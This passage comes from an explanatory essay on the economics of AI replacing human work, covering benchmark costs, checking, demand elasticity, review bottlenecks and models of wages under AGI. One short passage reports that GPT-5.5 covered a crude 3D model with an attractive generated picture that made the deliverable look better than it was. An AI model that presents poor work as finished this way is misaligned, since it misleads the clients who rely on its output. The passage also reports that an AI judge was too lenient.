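- w, the share of attempts that pass
- H, the human price

The firm always pays M and R. It pays H as well when the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − w. The expected cost is therefore

C = M + R + (1 − w)H

Trying AI first pays if C is less than H. Taking H − wH from both sides leaves

M + R < wH

So the firm saves money only if the AI and the checking together cost less than the human price multiplied by the success rate. For the report, M + R is $50 and H is $150. If every AI report passes, the replacement cost is $50, as the example assumed. If four in five pass, it is $50 + 0.2 × $150 = $80. If one in three passes, it is $150, the same as the human price, so the firm saves nothing.

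Patwardhan and colleagues made this calculation for GDPval. On average, a task cost $361 when a professional did it, and checking an AI deliverable took 109 minutes and cost $86. The amounts below are calculated from these averages.

| Model | Success rate | Try once, then use a person | Keep trying until it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $402 | $689 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $342 | $297 |
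| o3 | 35.2% | $321 | $246 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $307 | $222 |

GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task to run, which was 474 times cheaper than a professional. After including the cost of checking its work and redoing the failures, it was only 1.18 times cheaper. GPT-4o was even cheaper to run, but a firm that tried it first would have spent $41 more per task than one that never used AI.

The last column assumes that every new attempt has the same chance of passing, so the firm needs 1/w attempts on average and pays M + R for each. If the AI failed because it can't do the task, the firm gains nothing by trying again. Patwardhan and colleagues think their figures, if anything, understate the benefit of using AI, because people learn to write better instructions and check the output faster. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the task.

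At GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9 per cent, with the other costs unchanged, the expected cost per task would fall to about $141, including $86 for checking. Even an AI that never failed would cost about $87 a task, roughly a quarter of the professional's price, if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each result. Reducing the cost much further would require cheaper checking or less of it.

The formula leaves out the damage from errors that nobody catches. The experts rated about 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, for example for recommending fraud or giving a wrong diagnosis, which is nearly 2 per cent of all tasks. If the checker misses one in ten of these and each miss costs the firm $10,000, the expected loss is about $18 a task, a third of the $54 GPT-5 saves.

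It also assumes that the professional's work is always acceptable and needs no checking, which favours people. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes an experiment in which Mercor, a company that builds AI tests, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of four accounting tasks. They scored about 37 per cent on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes, at about a tenth of the cost. The sample is tiny and the tasks were unusually well defined, but an employer who had relied on those accountants would also have had to pay for checking and corrections, which H leaves out.

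### The same sum for freelance projects

AI has much lower success rates on the Remote Labor Index. The 240 projects cost $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, and the median price is $200. (Mazeika and colleagues state an average of $632.60, which doesn't match their total.) The table gives the most a client could spend per project on AI and checking combined without losing money by trying AI first.

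| Model | Success rate | Limit at $600 | Limit at $200 | Spending cap in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $13 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $32 | $150 |

A client who spent the full $150 on Fable 5 for a $600 project would pay $150 + 0.842 × $600 = $655 on average, before the cost of checking. At that level of spending, AI would save money only on projects worth more than about $950. But the $150 is a cap, and the Center for AI Safety set its caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. Its announcement does not give the average spending. If Fable 5 used $60 a project and checking cost $20, the client would save about $15 on a $600 project and lose $48 on a $200 one.

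Checking the AI's output might well cost more than $20. The test's evaluators took an average of 11 minutes in 2025, compared with 109 minutes for GDPval's, but they could compare the output with the freelancer's finished work, which a client trying to avoid hiring the freelancer would not have.

The limits in the table also assume that AI succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Using dollars earned removes that assumption. The client saves the human price of the projects that succeed, so the break-even amount per project is dollars earned divided by the total number of projects. For Manus in 2025 that was $1,720 ÷ 240, or about $7, compared with $15 when calculated from its success rate and the average price. If Fable 5's successes were cheaper than average to the same degree, its limit would be about $45 rather than $95.

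On the other hand, a sensible client would try AI only on some projects. In the 2025 test, the agents did comparatively well at editing audio, making logos and writing code for data visualisations. A client who can pick out projects with an even chance of success can spend up to half the human price on AI and checking. Picking them out takes some skill, and length is not much of a guide, because the success rate falls as projects get longer on GDPval but not on the Remote Labor Index.

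### A matched output is not a matched job

A high score on these tests means that AI can do a task once somebody has defined it. GDPval's requests give the model all the information it needs. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Office workers can spend much of the day finding out what the client wants and which spreadsheet is current.

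The tests also give the AI one set of instructions and take one result, so it cannot ask questions or show a draft. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that requires a team or contact with the client, such as tutoring. Its designers accept that an AI could score 100 per cent and still be worse than people at the kinds of remote work they had to leave out.

A third test, APEX-Agents, is somewhat more realistic. Its tasks are in banking, consulting and corporate law, with the relevant files hidden among duplicates and abandoned projects. Brand and Burnham reported a top score of 30 per cent in February 2026. By September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed 75.5 per cent, although on a newer version of the test. Disorderly files are evidently not much of a barrier. Each task is still a single request, and an AI judge marks the answer against a list of required facts.

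Workers are also expected to notice when their own work is bad. For one project in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it.

An AI judge can make the same mistake. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's, and tuned it to match human evaluators on older models. On newer models it was much more lenient than the human evaluators, passing 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects to their 6.3 per cent, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's to their 8.3 per cent. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress, but it accepts too much bad work to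 replace a human checker. Human evaluators had rejected at least 56 per cent of the Opus 4.8 projects it accepted, and at least 65 per cent of the GPT-5.5 ones. GDPval's automated grader did better, agreeing with human experts 66 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. But that result is for 2025 models, and the Remote Labor Index judge also looked reliable until newer models arrived.

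Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores on these tests would mean a change in how people do their jobs, as they spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it. That seems right as a reading of the tests, but an employer might still need fewer people to plan and check the work than it once needed to do it. The number needed can't be determined from a score on a single task.

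### Turning job cuts into lost wages

All of these methods price the work, but the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026) introduces a tool that prices the loss to workers. It combines the job cuts that employers attribute to AI with the average salary of the affected workers to estimate the impact per person in each US state.

According to the announcement, losing one software engineer's job means losing at least $90,000 a year in wages. In the simplest calculation, a state with 3 million residents that lost 1,000 such jobs would lose at least $90 million a year, or $30 per resident.

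The Center acknowledges that the dashboard leaves out re-employment, productivity gains and any jobs that AI creates. Re-employment alone could greatly change the result. An engineer who finds an equally well-paid job after six months has lost $45,000, while one who takes a job at $60,000 a year loses $30,000 a year for as long as the lower pay lasts. The reliability of the job-cut figures also depends on whether employers give accurate reasons for their layoffs.

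The announcement describes the $90,000 as money leaving the local economy, and much of it may well leave the state. Some of what the employer used to pay the engineer now goes to the AI supplier, and the rest goes to the firm's owners or, if competition forces prices down, to its customers. For the country as a whole, lost wages therefore measure how much income has moved away from the workers who were cut, not how much poorer everyone is.

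## What cheaper output does to the number of workers needed

An AI system that writes a whole report for $50 is an extreme case. In many jobs AI does only part of the work, such as a first draft. Each report then takes less human time, so the same number of reports needs fewer writers. But reports also become cheaper, and people usually buy more of something when its price falls. Employment in the trade can therefore rise or fall.

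### Three effects of automating a task

Economists often study this with a model in which production consists of many tasks, each done by a person or a machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use it in *Automation and New Tasks* to separate three effects on labour demand.

When a machine takes over a task, employers stop paying people to do it, and less of the money from each sale goes to wages. This is the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the other direction, because the product becomes cheaper, buyers want more of it, and employers need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Some of the extra demand for workers appears in other industries, where buyers can spend the money they save.

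The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks for people. If reports cost a third as much, clients might start asking for weekly updates, and someone would have to decide what goes into them. In the model, new tasks always raise both labour demand and the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why US employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks had appeared more slowly and productivity had grown less.

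Forecasts tend to leave out new tasks because nobody can list them in advance. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) notes that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers as an occupation before 1990, or data scientists before 2018. Such work often pays well at first. According to the MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, people in new kinds of work earn a premium because their expertise is scarce. But they are usually not the people whose old work disappeared. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers, according to Autor and Thompson.

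### When AI writes the draft

Suppose an AI draft costs $10 and cuts the writer's time on each report to a quarter. The writer's labour then costs $37.50 per report instead of $150, which brings the total to $47.50. Each writer can finish 160 reports a month instead of 40. If buyers still want only 400 reports a month, the work takes 2.5 writers instead of ten.

How many reports buyers will want depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. If this elasticity, e, is the same at every price, sales grow by a factor of (150 ÷ 47.50)^e. Each report needs a quarter of the labour, so employment as a share of its old level is

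0.25 × (150 ÷ 47.50)^e

For a trade that used to employ ten writers, this gives:

| Elasticity | Reports sold a month | Buyers' total spending | Writers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $19,000 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 711 | $33,800 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 1,263 | $60,000 | 7.9 |
| 1.21 | 1,600 | $76,000 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2,245 | $106,600 | 14 |

Employment falls to 44 per cent of its old level at an elasticity of 0.5 and to 79 per cent at 1, but rises to 140 per cent at 1.5. The break-even point is about 1.21. It is above 1 because $10 of every $47.50 that buyers spend now goes to the AI supplier. At an elasticity of 1, extra sales make up for the lower price and buyers still spend $60,000, but only 79 per cent of that is left for writers.

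A more expensive draft would be worse for writers even if it saved them as much time. At $50 a draft, the report costs $87.50 and the break-even elasticity rises to about 2.6. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment would fall to 56 per cent of its old level instead of rising to 140 per cent. Economists sometimes call this kind of technology "so-so", meaning it is good enough to replace labour but doesn't make the product much cheaper.

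The calculation also assumes that competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to buyers. If firms keep half of it, the price falls only to $98.75, and employment drops to 47 per cent at an elasticity of 1.5. If they keep all of it, buyers have no reason to order more, and only 2.5 writers keep their jobs whatever the elasticity.

Another assumption is that firms can still hire as many writers as they want at $6,000 a month. Suppose instead that the trade has exactly ten writers and nobody can join or leave. Pay then has to adjust until buyers want all 1,600 reports the ten can produce. At an elasticity of 1.5, monthly pay rises from $6,000 to about $7,900, and at an elasticity of 1, it falls from $6,000 to $4,400. At 0.5, no wage is low enough to keep all ten busy, because buyers would take 1,600 reports only at about $9.40 each, which is less than the AI draft costs.

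The relevant elasticity is that of demand for the whole trade's output. A single firm that cuts its price also takes customers from its rivals, so it can hire more writers while the trade employs fewer. A manager whose orders rise sharply after a price cut may therefore badly misjudge the future of the occupation.

Elasticity can also fall as a product gets cheaper. A client who already has a report on every contract won't order another at any price. Food is the classic example, because it became cheaper but people can only eat so much. Imas notes that about 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900 and less than 2 per cent are today, even though farms produce far more.

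Even if demand stays elastic, employment does not keep rising as AI improves. If an AI draft costs $10 and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, employment peaks at about 149 per cent of its old level, when a report takes 13 per cent of the writer's former time. Employment falls to 47 per cent of its old level when a report takes 1 per cent of that time, and to zero when AI needs no human help. AI could therefore increase employment in a trade for years before reducing it.

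### Which tasks the machine takes

The writer's wage probably won't stay at $6,000, because a job without drafting is a different job that suits different people. For the bookkeepers and warehouse clerks mentioned earlier, Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) gives the US figures, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| Occupation | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
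|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million (−32%) | $13.07 | $18.17 (+39%) |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million (+175%) | $14.30 | $12.43 (−13%) |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the expertise that the remaining work requires. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task in the job that has not been automated. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic but left difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job. Inventory systems and handheld scanners left mostly counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do, so more people competed for that work.

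Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 occupations by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks that each job had lost, kept or gained. They counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field, such as plumbing or ornithology. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 per cent. But employment fell in occupations where the work became more expert and grew where it became less so.

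Separately, employment rose in occupations that gained tasks and fell in those that lost them. The amount of work left in a job affects how many workers employers want, while the difficulty of that work affects how many people can do it.

The explanation is more convincing for warehouses than for bookkeeping. If every bookkeeper already had to be able to do the hardest reconciliations, removing the filing would not disqualify anyone. The job becomes harder to enter only if it also gains harder tasks, or if weaker clerks used to leave the hard cases to colleagues. A simpler possible explanation is that each clerk could do more work and businesses didn't need much more bookkeeping, as in the low-elasticity rows of the report writers' table. Autor and Thompson rule this out by assuming an elasticity above one, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is a plausible alternative.

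Easier entry can't fully explain the growth in warehouse employment either. A 13 per cent fall in pay could raise employment by 175 per cent on its own only if employers were extraordinarily sensitive to wages. The growth of online shopping must have created much of the demand for workers. Amazon, now the second-largest private employer in the United States, pioneered the systems that simplified the work. An undercover worker there said in 2013, "we are machines, we are robots". Amazon now hopes to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would take over the simple physical tasks. Autor and Thompson expect the remaining jobs to become scarcer, more technical and better paid, reversing the earlier change.

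The same task can also be easy in one occupation and require expertise in another. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a central skill for an editorial assistant, so an AI proofreader frees the professor's time and makes the assistant easier to replace. For report writers, the effect on pay depends largely on whether drafting was the hard part of the job. If the hard part was judging what a contract means for the client, those who do it well could earn more than $6,000. If AI also supplies the judgement and leaves people to collect documents and phone clients, far more people could do the job, and it would probably pay less.

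### When another step limits the result

The report calculation assumes that every finished report can go straight to a buyer. Suppose instead that a senior reviewer must approve each one and can approve 200 a month. Before AI, the firm had ten writers and two reviewers. With AI drafts, the ten writers can finish 1,600 reports a month, but the two reviewers can still approve only 400, and the other 1,200 are worth nothing until the firm hires more reviewers. If buyers want 1,600 reports, the firm could hire six more reviewers. Or it could keep two reviewers and only 2.5 writers.

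Software is a good place to look for this problem because developers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 probably used it privately.

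AI coding tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. Together they raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 180 per cent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and releases, or packaged versions for users, by 30 per cent. Lines of code rose about seventeenfold, but that figure means little because AI tends to write wordy code.

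Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The crucial number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. (It is a different quantity from the price elasticity of demand.) They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the output of one stage grows by a factor of A and people put no more effort into the next, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

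(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.55 times as many edited files, and the actual figure was 1.51. Repeating the calculation for each stage up to the last predicts 9 per cent more releases, and the actual increase was 10 per cent. Demirer and colleagues chose the numbers in the formula to fit these data, so the close match is not strong evidence for the model. The formula still shows how severe a bottleneck can be, since even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59 per cent.

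Agents did better than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. The figures of 180 and 30 per cent therefore apply to a particular period, and the gap could narrow as AI takes on more of the process.

More releases also didn't mean more use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new Android apps and Chrome extensions increased as well. But the total ratings or downloads that each month's new releases received in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent.

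Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and try them. Either would limit the demand for developers, at least for this kind of software. But downloads are a crude measure of value, because an app that saves three people an hour a day would look like a failure. The study also leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which could be where cheaper code helps most.

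*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company, a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer got into the product. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

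AI may not account for the full doubling. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a gain of about 46 per cent. AI's effect on the whole company lies somewhere between that and the full doubling, because some of the shared changes, such as AI reviewers, may also have helped. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But none of these figures measures what the extra code was worth to customers, just as a count of 40 reports does not measure a writer's value.

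The company did not employ fewer people to write code. Its total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer roughly doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of the additional people may have been managers, who increased their output more than anyone else.

Reviewing was harder to expand. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated review expanded instead, from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

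A firm with this problem can move people to the stage that is delaying the rest. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that Demirer recommends smaller coding teams. The firm can then retrain or hire people for the later stages, or keep all its developers and run more teams.

The company in He and colleagues' study mostly chose to automate the bottleneck, code review. So far the damage seems small, since the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat. That measure would miss slower problems, such as code that nobody on the staff understands any more. But if automated review proves good enough, reviewers will be in the same position as the writers, and a shortage of people to check AI's work will protect fewer jobs than it seems to now.

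## What people would earn if machines could do all work

In the examples so far, people kept some of the work because AI could not do all of it. Somebody had to check the reports, review the code or reconcile the difficult accounts. Even if AI could do those things too, wages would not have to fall to zero, because AI runs on computing resources, or *compute*. A firm that uses compute for one job gives up what it could have produced with it in another. A person who does the job instead frees that compute, which is worth something to an employer.

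Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist, builds a model of wages and growth on this idea in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He and Daron Acemoglu also developed the task model of displacement and new tasks.

### People plus compute

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any kind of work:

X = L + Q/α

For reports, X is the number finished, L is the number people write, Q is the compute that goes into reports, and α is the compute it takes to write one. If a report takes 20 units of compute, and a firm adds 1,000 units to the work of a writer who produces 40 reports, the total is 40 + 1,000 ÷ 20 = 90 reports. Korinek's formula adds L and M directly, which treats people and machines as equivalent in all work. Restrepo's α can differ between kinds of work, and it can be very high where the work is physically difficult or customers would rather deal with a person.

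In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work, so AI could do any of it with enough compute, though it might not be worth the expense. Restrepo also assumes that total compute is limited at any moment but grows without end, and that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

*Bottleneck work* is work the economy needs to keep growing. More exactly, if output grows without limit, either the amount of this work or the value of one more unit of it must also grow without limit. Restrepo lists energy production, logistics, science and national security among the likely examples. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity while the economy keeps growing, and its price does not rise forever. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

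Suppose that only people maintain power lines. The number of people is limited, so as compute expands the rest of the economy, maintenance holds back growth and an extra hour of it becomes increasingly valuable. Eventually that hour is worth more than anything else the necessary compute could produce, and firms start using compute for maintenance. This happens to every bottleneck, however large its α, because α is finite and the value of an extra hour rises without limit. Work that isn't a bottleneck, such as a hotel receptionist's, may never become valuable enough to justify the compute.

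*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the survival of most human work as Restrepo's finding. Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility" that AI may never take over much of today's work. Nobody knows how much of that work is supplementary.

### The ceiling on a wage

Suppose a writer earns $6,000 a month for writing 40 reports, and then a machine can produce a complete report, with nobody checking it, for $20 of compute. The writer's work now saves an employer $800 of compute a month, so no employer will pay more than that for it.

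The writer can do other work, though. Suppose the same person could hold 30 client meetings a month, and AI would need $100 of compute for each. A month of meetings saves $3,000 of compute, so the writer does better to give up writing and hold meetings. The ceiling on pay then depends on the price of compute:

| Price of compute | Compute for 40 reports | Compute for 30 meetings | Most the writer can earn |
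|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $400 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| As above | $800 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Double | $1,600 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the price of compute doubles, the ceiling on pay returns to the old salary, so people who compete with AI benefit when chips or electricity are scarce. Better algorithms lower the ceiling. If AI learns to hold a meeting with half the compute, the ceiling on pay for that work halves.

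Restrepo writes the long-run wage as

W = A × CEU

Here A is the price of compute, measured in goods. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute needed to replicate the most compute-intensive work that someone with a given skill can do. In the model, A settles at a fixed positive level, even though computing has become much cheaper over the decades. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, doubling it eventually doubles output, so each additional unit of compute adds about the same amount.

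People doing supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than this ceiling, because firms would switch to compute if wages rose above it. People keep doing this work because their labour is cheap. Marx gave a similar example, in which the English did not use an American stone-breaking machine because the workers who broke stone were paid so little.

### A smaller share of a larger total

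If all work is bottleneck work, the economy's output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is total compute and H is everyone's work, measured in the compute it would take to replace. Before AGI, more computers can make each worker more productive. In this equation people and compute simply add up, so more compute raises output without raising anyone's wage.

Suppose 100 people earned $6,000 a month before AGI and earn $7,000 afterwards. The first column below gives the amount of compute as the number of such people needed to do the same work.

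| Compute | Total monthly income | Monthly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | $1.4 million | $7,000 | 50% |
| 900 people | $7 million | $7,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 people | $70 million | $7,000 | 1% |

Labour's share of income approaches zero even though nobody's pay falls. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, using a 2023 estimate, and a single human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. (Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined.) Eight billion brains come to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. If computing capacity doubled every two years, it would match that total in roughly 33 to 46 years, and the labour share could then be at most one half. This calculation is crude because AI may need much more or much less compute than a brain to do the same job.

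Restrepo also argues that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. With constant returns, they would make 1 per cent of what the economy made before AGI, and in Restrepo's starting economy, which has no compute, all of that output went to wages. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers had been adding, which is 1 per cent of the wage bill after AGI. If that wage bill were smaller than the one before AGI, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy has already made every change that would raise output, so total wages cannot have fallen.

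This argument applies to workers as a group, so the report writer can still drop from $6,000 to $3,000 while others gain. It also assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. People in a no-AGI zone would need land and energy too, and would have to bid against data centres for them. Restrepo replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that gain could go to landowners and not to people who rent their homes.

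Wages may also keep growing if AI does scientific research. Restrepo extends the model so that compute improves technology, which multiplies the output of both people and machines. In the long run, technology then grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 20 per cent a year and β is 2, technology grows by 10 per cent and output by 30 per cent. The equations imply that wages would also grow by 10 per cent a year, though Restrepo does not dwell on this. The labour share would still shrink towards zero.

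### Comparative advantage

Some economists think that human wages are safe because of comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The more productive country gains most by concentrating on the goods where its lead is greatest and buying the rest. If compute is limited, it could likewise go to the work where AI's lead over people is greatest, which would leave other work for people.

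In the example, people have a comparative advantage in meetings, because a month of meetings saves $3,000 of compute and a month of writing saves only $800. While compute is scarce, AI may write all the reports and people may hold all the meetings, as the principle suggests. But as compute grows, the number of reports multiplies while the number of meetings stays the same. Another report becomes less valuable compared with another meeting, until firms gain by using some compute for meetings. From then on, AI does both jobs, a meeting sells for the $100 of compute it takes, and a person who holds 30 meetings a month earns $3,000.

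Restrepo argues that the cost of compute sets the pay for any work that growth depends on. Comparative advantage explains only which work a person does, such as holding meetings instead of writing. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theory does not require both countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it can produce both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price.

Korinek argues that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade at a given time, but not that either side's gains will last. Horses still have a comparative advantage over engines in something, yet the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value. A wage can be positive and still too low to live on. Korinek thinks housing, energy and food might become more expensive relative to wages, because land and raw materials are harder to multiply than robots. A wage capped at $3,000 a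 month would then buy less than it does now.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to reach a much gloomier conclusion. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to do them. Over time, machines can do increasingly complex tasks. Wages collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity, because machines eventually do them all, but may rise forever if there is no maximum.

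New tasks for people are one way employment could recover from automation, as the previous section described. Korinek and Suh doubt that new tasks would help against AGI. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job, but it uses old abilities such as deciding what you want, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine with all the basic abilities can do new jobs as soon as they appear.

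Wages can collapse well before machines do everything. The table applies Korinek and Suh's formula to one of their examples. In this example, there are ten units of machinery for each unit of labour, and one task can hardly substitute for another. Output and wages both start at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
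| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first automation greatly benefits workers, because plentiful machines do the easy tasks and people are still needed for the rest. Then so many workers crowd into the few remaining human tasks that labour is no longer scarce. The wage falls by 85 per cent from its peak, even though machines still cannot do about 9 per cent of tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the automation of the first 82 per cent of tasks would have expected wages to keep rising.

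In the table the stock of machines is fixed. If people build more of them, labour becomes scarcer in comparison and wages rise, so pay depends on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of human-only tasks shrinks by 1% a year | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
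| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | Collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly learn many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse, then recover from about year nine |

If some tasks always remain for humans, wages depend on the speed of automation. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep rising as long as the share of human-only tasks shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year, which is roughly how fast the number of machines grows in the long run. Wages grow fastest when that share shrinks by 9 per cent a year. Both figures depend on assumed values for saving and productivity, so they are not forecasts.

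The wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is compatible with the rise in average wages in Restrepo's, because the two are measured from different baselines. Restrepo's theorem compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all. In the table, the wage likewise ends at 1.0, exactly its level before machines did any work. But people today already work with many machines, and the values Korinek and Suh chose to resemble the current economy imply that full automation would cut wages by about 64 per cent from today's level. Workers could therefore be much worse off than they are now, even if they earn no less than they would in a world without machines.

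Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise this objection in *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, where they find it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. The calculation above shows that workers' loss could be severe, at least if technology does not otherwise improve. Korinek and Suh find that automated research could make wages grow again after the collapse, as Restrepo's equations also imply.

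Scarce natural resources make workers' prospects worse. When Korinek and Suh give minerals a 10 per cent share of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Workers do better if society reserves enough jobs for people, or if a government slows automation. In one simulation, a government that wants the fastest wage growth waits 14 years before slowing automation. Wages keep rising, but the loss of output, small at first, grows until the country gives up almost all it could have produced. Taxing some of that output and paying it to workers would make them richer than slowing automation would, if they could rely on getting the money.

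### Scarce compute and the transition

These models are clearest about an end state that may be far away. For the time before then, Restrepo distinguishes periods when compute limits automation from periods when AI's abilities limit it. If AI can already hold client meetings but compute is too expensive, firms switch gradually, the writer's pay changes smoothly, and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful but AI can't yet hold meetings, the writer may earn a large premium, perhaps $9,000 a month. As soon as AI can hold them, the premium disappears and the writer can earn no more than the $3,000 ceiling.

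Lichtenberg sees such a premium in the pay of workers who build data centres, who earn about 32 per cent more than other construction workers. A building boom alone could produce that gap, even if AI had not taken over anyone's job.

Thompson and colleagues think compute will be a serious constraint. Ordinary processors improved by about 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for slower chips, and between 2014 and 2023 they did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. But algorithms also have theoretical limits, and if neither chips nor algorithms improved, the cost of compute would rise in proportion to the amount used. Firms might then stop adding compute before it was worth automating everything,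 and the economy would never reach Restrepo's end state.

One of their examples is out of date. In October 2025 they cited the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, as 16 per cent, against an average of 62 per cent for people. Models released since then have scored far higher. But their argument is mainly about cost, and a high score does not show that AI can do the work cheaply. Expensive compute is mostly good for workers, since it postpones automation and raises the ceiling on wages.

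Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that doubling all work doubles its value to people. As people get richer, they spend their money differently, and they can have enough of some things. In Restrepo's model, compute keeps its price only if its extra output stays as valuable as before. If people have enough of what compute can make, the price of compute falls, and so does the ceiling on wages.

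Thompson and colleagues have a further objection, which makes AGI seem nearer. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to do all work, but nobody wants to watch a computer imitate an athlete. They point out that growth does not require AI to do everything. It is enough that AI can do a set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit, so people could keep some jobs permanently and still lose their central place in the economy.

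Forecasts for the next few years are much more modest. Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 per cent of jobs within a decade. For a worker planning for the 2030s, the transition probably matters more than a world where machines can do all work.

### What happens when nobody needs the worker

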